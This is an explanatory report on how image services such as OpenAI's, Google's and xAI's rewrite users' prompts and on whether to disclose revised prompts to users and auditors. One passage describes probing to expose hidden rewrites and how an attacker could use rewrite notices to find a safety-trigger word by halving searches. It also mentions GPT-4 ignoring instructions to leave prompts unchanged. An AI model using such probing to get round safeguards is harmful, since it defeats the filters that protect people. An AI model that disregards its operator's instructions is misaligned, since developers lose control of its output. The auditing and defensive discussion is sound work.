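OpenAI offers two routes to the same image models. In one, the image generation tool, a general-purpose language model revises the prompt, and OpenAI returns the new text in a field called revised_prompt. Developers can set the picture's size, quality, format, compression and background, and choose between generating and editing, but no listed option turns off rewriting. They could ask the language model to pass the prompt on unchanged, but it may not comply, since GPT-4 often ignored such an instruction in Jahani and colleagues' experiment.

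The other route, the Image API, sends the developer's prompt to the image model without passing it through a separate language model. OpenAI's *Images*, the reference page for this API, still lists the revised_prompt field but adds that GPT Image models don't return it. OpenAI has retired DALL-E 3, which did. Calling the image model directly is the closest a developer can get to turning off rewriting in OpenAI's API, but it may not turn it off completely. GPT-Image-2.6 still plans each picture, at a low, medium or high setting, with high as the default. OpenAI warns that higher settings can "introduce unwanted changes". A developer who wants the user's words followed closely should call the image model directly, choose the low setting and still check the pictures.

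Google's switch for Imagen was simpler, and developers could turn the rewriter off by setting enhancePrompt to false. In the Google Cloud console, a "Help me write" button opened a window with the enhanced prompt, which the user could edit before inserting it. This is the clearest example of a major company's product letting users edit the revised prompt, although only people who pressed the button saw the revised prompt.

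With the rewriter on, Google Cloud returned the revised prompt only when the original had fewer than 30 words. Google doesn't explain the limit or say whether the rewriter also changed longer prompts. Huang and colleagues found that rewriting tends to lower scores on long prompts, so if the rewriter did change them, developers couldn't see the revisions they most needed to check.

The Imagen switch may no longer be usable. *Imagen 4 on GCP Vertex AI*, a page on a site that tracks models, lists Imagen 4 as retired from Google's cloud platform on June 30, 2026. In *Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 publisher models return 404*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user with a new project reported that they couldn't reach any Imagen model but could generate pictures with Gemini. Neither is an official announcement, but both are consistent with Google's plan to shut Imagen down. The Nano Banana models that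 replace Imagen have a thinking level setting, but it doesn't turn a separate rewriter on or off. For video, Google Cloud's *Turn the prompt rewriter off* describes a console setting for Veo, but the page is an older copy, so developers may want to check that their version of Veo still has the setting.

xAI moved in the opposite direction, returning an empty string where the revised prompt used to be. *Grok Imagine Image*, a reseller's documentation page, shows the odd result. It lists the field as required and describes it as the enhanced prompt behind the image, but the sample response contains only a pair of quotation marks.

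SpaceXSI's *Release Notes*, the change log for xAI's API, has entries for March 2026 on speech, batch processing and a new chat model, but none on the emptied field that month or in the months up to November. A developer who relied on the log wouldn't have known that the field's text had been removed. xAI's *Image & Video Overview*, updated in November 2026, doesn't mention rewriting.

### What auditors lose when the field goes blank

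An empty revised-prompt field can mean that nobody rewrote the prompt, that the rewriter left it unchanged, or that the provider rewrote it and withheld the result. Microsoft told Azure customers that if a deployment doesn't return a revised prompt, prompt transformation isn't available for that model. That rule would mislead an auditor of xAI, which Urman and colleagues say still rewrites prompts.

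Without the revised prompt, an auditor can't trace a fault, such as the pyramids in pictures of Egypt, to its cause. Urman and colleagues had the revised prompts, and could trace an average of 33 to 46% of the distinctive words in the picture descriptions, depending on the system, to words that were already distinctive in those prompts. They couldn't have done this from the pictures alone.

The auditor also can't repeat the causal experiment or compare the two prompts fact by fact. Comparisons between companies are limited too, since Urman and colleagues could cover only OpenAI and Google.

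An auditor can still test for rewriting indirectly by comparing pictures made with and without the rewriter, if the provider offers both options. A prompt that ends with "a person holding a sign that says" may also make inserted words appear on the sign. These tests can show that something changed the request, but they seldom recover the full rewritten prompt, and a provider can block the second test without disclosing anything.

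A provider with a good reason to withhold the text could at least replace the empty string with a status such as "not rewritten", "unchanged" or "changed, text withheld". Auditors could then count rewrites, even if they couldn't read them.

### What users say they want to know

Users have had little say in these decisions. For *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) asked 109 people about the system prompts of text chatbots. They first sorted 1,309 real system prompts into seven topics, such as safety, communication style and the AI's role. They then showed participants examples of each topic and asked about benefits, risks, transparency and control, using mock-ups of a chat window to illustrate when and how a product might disclose its instructions.

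| Subject | Participants' answers |
|---|---|
| Awareness | 43.1% knew that system prompts exist, and 45% suspected it |
| Transparency | 67.9% wanted it, 21.1% said it depends, and 11% didn't want it |
| Preferred form | The complete prompt (27.0%) or a summary of it (22.8%) |
| Preferred moment | First use (59.8%), system updates (54.6%), or whenever they open the settings (54.6%) |
| Influence | 78.9% wanted some, but only 8.3% wanted unrestricted editing |

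The paper's headline figure of 89% in favor of transparency includes both participants who wanted it and those who said it depends. Some of the second group wanted to see the instructions when the chatbot handled sensitive data or gave legal, medical or financial advice, but saw less need in routine use. One participant became curious when the AI ignored or refused "innocent requests". This supports telling users when the system changes, ignores or refuses their request, as well as on a settings page.

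Few participants wanted to edit the system prompt freely. More preferred to set a few preferences (20.2%) or choose from ready-made options (14.7%), and one worried about not knowing what their changes would do to the output. Editing a revised prompt is easier than editing a system prompt because the change affects only the next picture, so this result doesn't count against an operator making the revised prompt editable.

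The study is limited as evidence about rewriting because it covers standing instructions, not changes to the user's own words, and because 44% of participants used AI at least daily. Neumann and colleagues also recorded what people said they wanted, but didn't test whether they would read a disclosure in a real product or whether reading it would help them.

### An editable list of requirements

A long revised prompt is hard to check, even when the user can see it. Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, tested a different arrangement, in which the system asks about missing details and keeps a visible list of the answers. It works as follows:

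1. The user types a short prompt. In the paper's example, Sarah, who belongs to a hiking club, asks for "an app icon for hiking".
2. The system asks what the main element should be and shows pictures of mountains, backpacks, boots and trails. Sarah chooses the mountains, though she could have typed another answer.
3. The system adds the choice to a requirements panel next to the question. Sarah can change any item there or add her own.
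4. The system picks its next question in light of the answers so far.
5. When Sarah clicks "Submit", a language model turns the list into a full prompt, and the generator draws the icon.

The list is a set of pairs, each with a feature v and its value s. If the user answers a question about feature q with the value a, the new list is

Rₜ₊₁ = Rₜ ∪ {(q, a)}

For Sarah, the first answer adds the pair (main element, mountains).

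The system tries to ask the question that will remove the most uncertainty about what the user wants, whereas a silent rewriter would guess the answer. A standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each answer. In an invented example, the system assigns equal probability to four options for the main element, so the entropy is 2 bits. For the style, it assigns 90% to flat colors and 10% to a photograph, so the entropy is 0.47 bits. Asking Sarah about the main element first should therefore remove more uncertainty.

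In a study, 128 participants chose their own tasks and rated the pictures as 19.8% closer to what they had intended than those from manual prompting, without reporting a greater workload. Wen and colleagues also found that the questions helped some participants discover preferences they couldn't have put into words at the start. In separate tests on two benchmarks, the method produced pictures closer to the intended ones than ordinary prompting did, and in fewer steps.

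The study compared this design with people writing and revising their own prompts, so it doesn't show that the list beats a silent rewriter. Participants also got picture questions and an editable list together, and either could have produced the gain. The list is still better for disclosure, because a user can check "main element: mountains" much faster than a paragraph about light and texture. But the language model could add unwanted details when it writes the final prompt, so the operator should make that text available too.

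### Reasons to keep rewrites secret

Many people who want disclosure accept that there are arguments against it. In Neumann and colleagues' survey, 72.5% of participants considered security risks a valid objection to publishing system prompts, and 57% said the same of misuse.

**Evasion.** If a service shows an attacker exactly which words it replaced, the attacker can try others. This is a real risk, particularly with automated attacks that send thousands of prompts. Disclosure helps an attacker less with a single request, because the picture already shows that the named person or the blood is missing. The risk also applies only to safety edits, since knowing that the rewriter added a sunset or made a medieval king South Asian doesn't help anyone evade a safeguard.

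A company that has spent a lot on its rewriter may want to keep revised prompts secret, because a competitor could collect them with the originals and train a copy. This worry is reasonable, since developers of open rewriters do train on such pairs. But OpenAI gives revised prompts to every developer who uses its image generation tool, so it apparently considers the risk acceptable. A company can also keep its method secret and still tell users that it changed their prompt.

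Few people want to read a ninety-word rewritten prompt every time they ask for a picture. Neumann and colleagues' participants also gave information overload as one of their main personal reasons against transparency. The obvious remedy is a short notice that expands to show the full text. A selective rewriter such as SPOT also needs far fewer notices than one like POSI, which changes most harmless requests.

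The arguments against secrecy support different amounts of disclosure. Consent requires the least, since a clear notice before the first picture lets users decide whether to accept rewriting. Users need to see the revised text to correct an error like Gemini's. Accountability requires letting someone outside the company check many rewrites, though this could be an auditor with confidential access.

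The case for showing users the added text is much stronger than the case for hiding it when the additions are meant to improve picture quality or carry out a policy on depicting people. It is harder to decide whether to show safety edits, because the full text helps attackers as well as honest users.

### Disclosing the change without the rule

An operator can often reveal that it changed a request without revealing exactly how it decided to. For example, a user might learn that the service replaced a politician's name, but not how the detector recognizes politicians, which spellings it misses or what score triggers a rewrite. A general policy against pictures of real politicians should be public anyway, since users can't follow a rule they don't know.

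The separation weakens over many requests. Suppose a prompt has 16 words, and one of them always triggers a safety rewrite. If the service reports each safety rewrite, an attacker can find the trigger in four tries (log₂ 16) by testing half of the remaining words each time. Real detectors also use context, which slows the search.

Hiding the notice would make this search slower and its answers less certain, but it wouldn't prevent the search, because the attacker could still compare pictures. An operator can get some of the same protection by limiting how many safety rewrites one account can trigger, while still telling users when their prompts are changed.

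A vague notice such as "we adjusted your prompt" reveals less to an attacker because the service also shows it for edits that only improve quality. But a history teacher who asks for a picture of a field hospital can't tell from it whether the service improved the lighting or removed the wounded. Naming the category of the change, such as "violence" or "real people", is a better compromise. If attacks are a proven problem, the operator can withhold the exact wording of safety edits from users and keep it for auditors.

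### What the law requires

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the US guidance on buying language models seems to require a company to tell users that it rewrote their prompt.

Article 50 contains the AI Act's main transparency duties. Providers must make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated pictures, audio, video and text in a form that software can detect. Anyone who uses AI professionally to create a deepfake generally has to disclose that the content is artificial. A service could do all this and still hide the revised prompt. For example, it could label a family portrait as AI-generated without disclosing that a rewriter chose the family's ethnicities. This reading is based on the text adopted in 2024. EU legislators amended the Act in 2026, so an operator should check the current wording and deadlines with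 a lawyer.

In December 2025, following the executive order of that July, the US Office of Management and Budget issued its guidance on language models that federal agencies buy. In it, the office asks for documents such as an acceptable use policy and a model card. The agency receives these documents as a customer, but a notice about a rewrite is meant for the person who typed the prompt.

The order gives vendors an indirect reason to disclose rewrites, since disclosing the system prompt is one way to comply. Revised prompts would be better evidence than the system prompt of what the rewriter did, and an agency that wants them should require them in the contract.

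### A model notice

The notice should appear beside the picture and name the change in everyday words. For the "a family" prompt, it could read:

> **We added details to your prompt.** You didn't describe the people or the place, so we chose a picnic in a park and an ethnicity for each person.
> See the full prompt | Edit it | Use my exact words

For a request that named a politician, it could read:

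> **We changed your prompt to follow our rules.** We don't make pictures of real politicians, so we replaced the name with a general description.
> Edit your request | Report a mistake

Software should build the notice from the recorded changes, because a chatbot asked to explain them afterward may guess. The "Use my exact words" button also has to bypass the rewriter in software, not just tell it to change nothing. With the rewriter bypassed, the safety filters can still block the request, and the generator's defaults will determine what any people it depicts look like.

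### A record of each rewrite

The record below is for an invented request. Its random draws use the US population shares from the earlier example of the nurse.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Number, time and a coded account identifier |
| Original prompt | "A dentist greeting a patient, flat colors" |
| Revised prompt | "A dentist, a Hispanic woman, greets a white man in a bright clinic. Flat colors, clean outlines." |
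| Additions and reasons | Gender and ethnicity (policy on depicting people); clinic and outlines (picture quality) |
| Removals and reasons | None |
| Random draws | Dentist: 0.71 for gender, 0.64 for ethnicity. Patient: 0.22 and 0.31 |
| Versions | Rewriter, its system prompt, generator, filters and population figures |
| Filter decisions | Prompt passed, picture passed |
| Notice | The text the user saw, and whether they opened the full prompt |
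| User's response | Removed "clean outlines" and generated again |

The revised prompt in the record has to be the exact text the generator received, including any changes by a second rewriter or filter. The operator should also record refused requests and prompts that the rewriter left unchanged. Without them, an auditor can't calculate how often the rewriter intervenes or compare how it treats different groups.

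Users' responses are the easiest test cases to collect. If hundreds of people delete the same added detail, the rewriter probably shouldn't add it. Frequent use of the "exact words" button on long prompts would suggest that the operator should stop rewriting them.

Prompts can contain names, medical details and other private information, so the record creates a privacy risk. OpenAI advises developers to hash a username or email address (convert it into a code) before sending it as an account identifier. An operator can do the same in its records, but it should still treat those records as personal data because the code links all of one person's requests. It can also limit access to the full prompts and delete them after a fixed period, while keeping counts of each type of change for longer.
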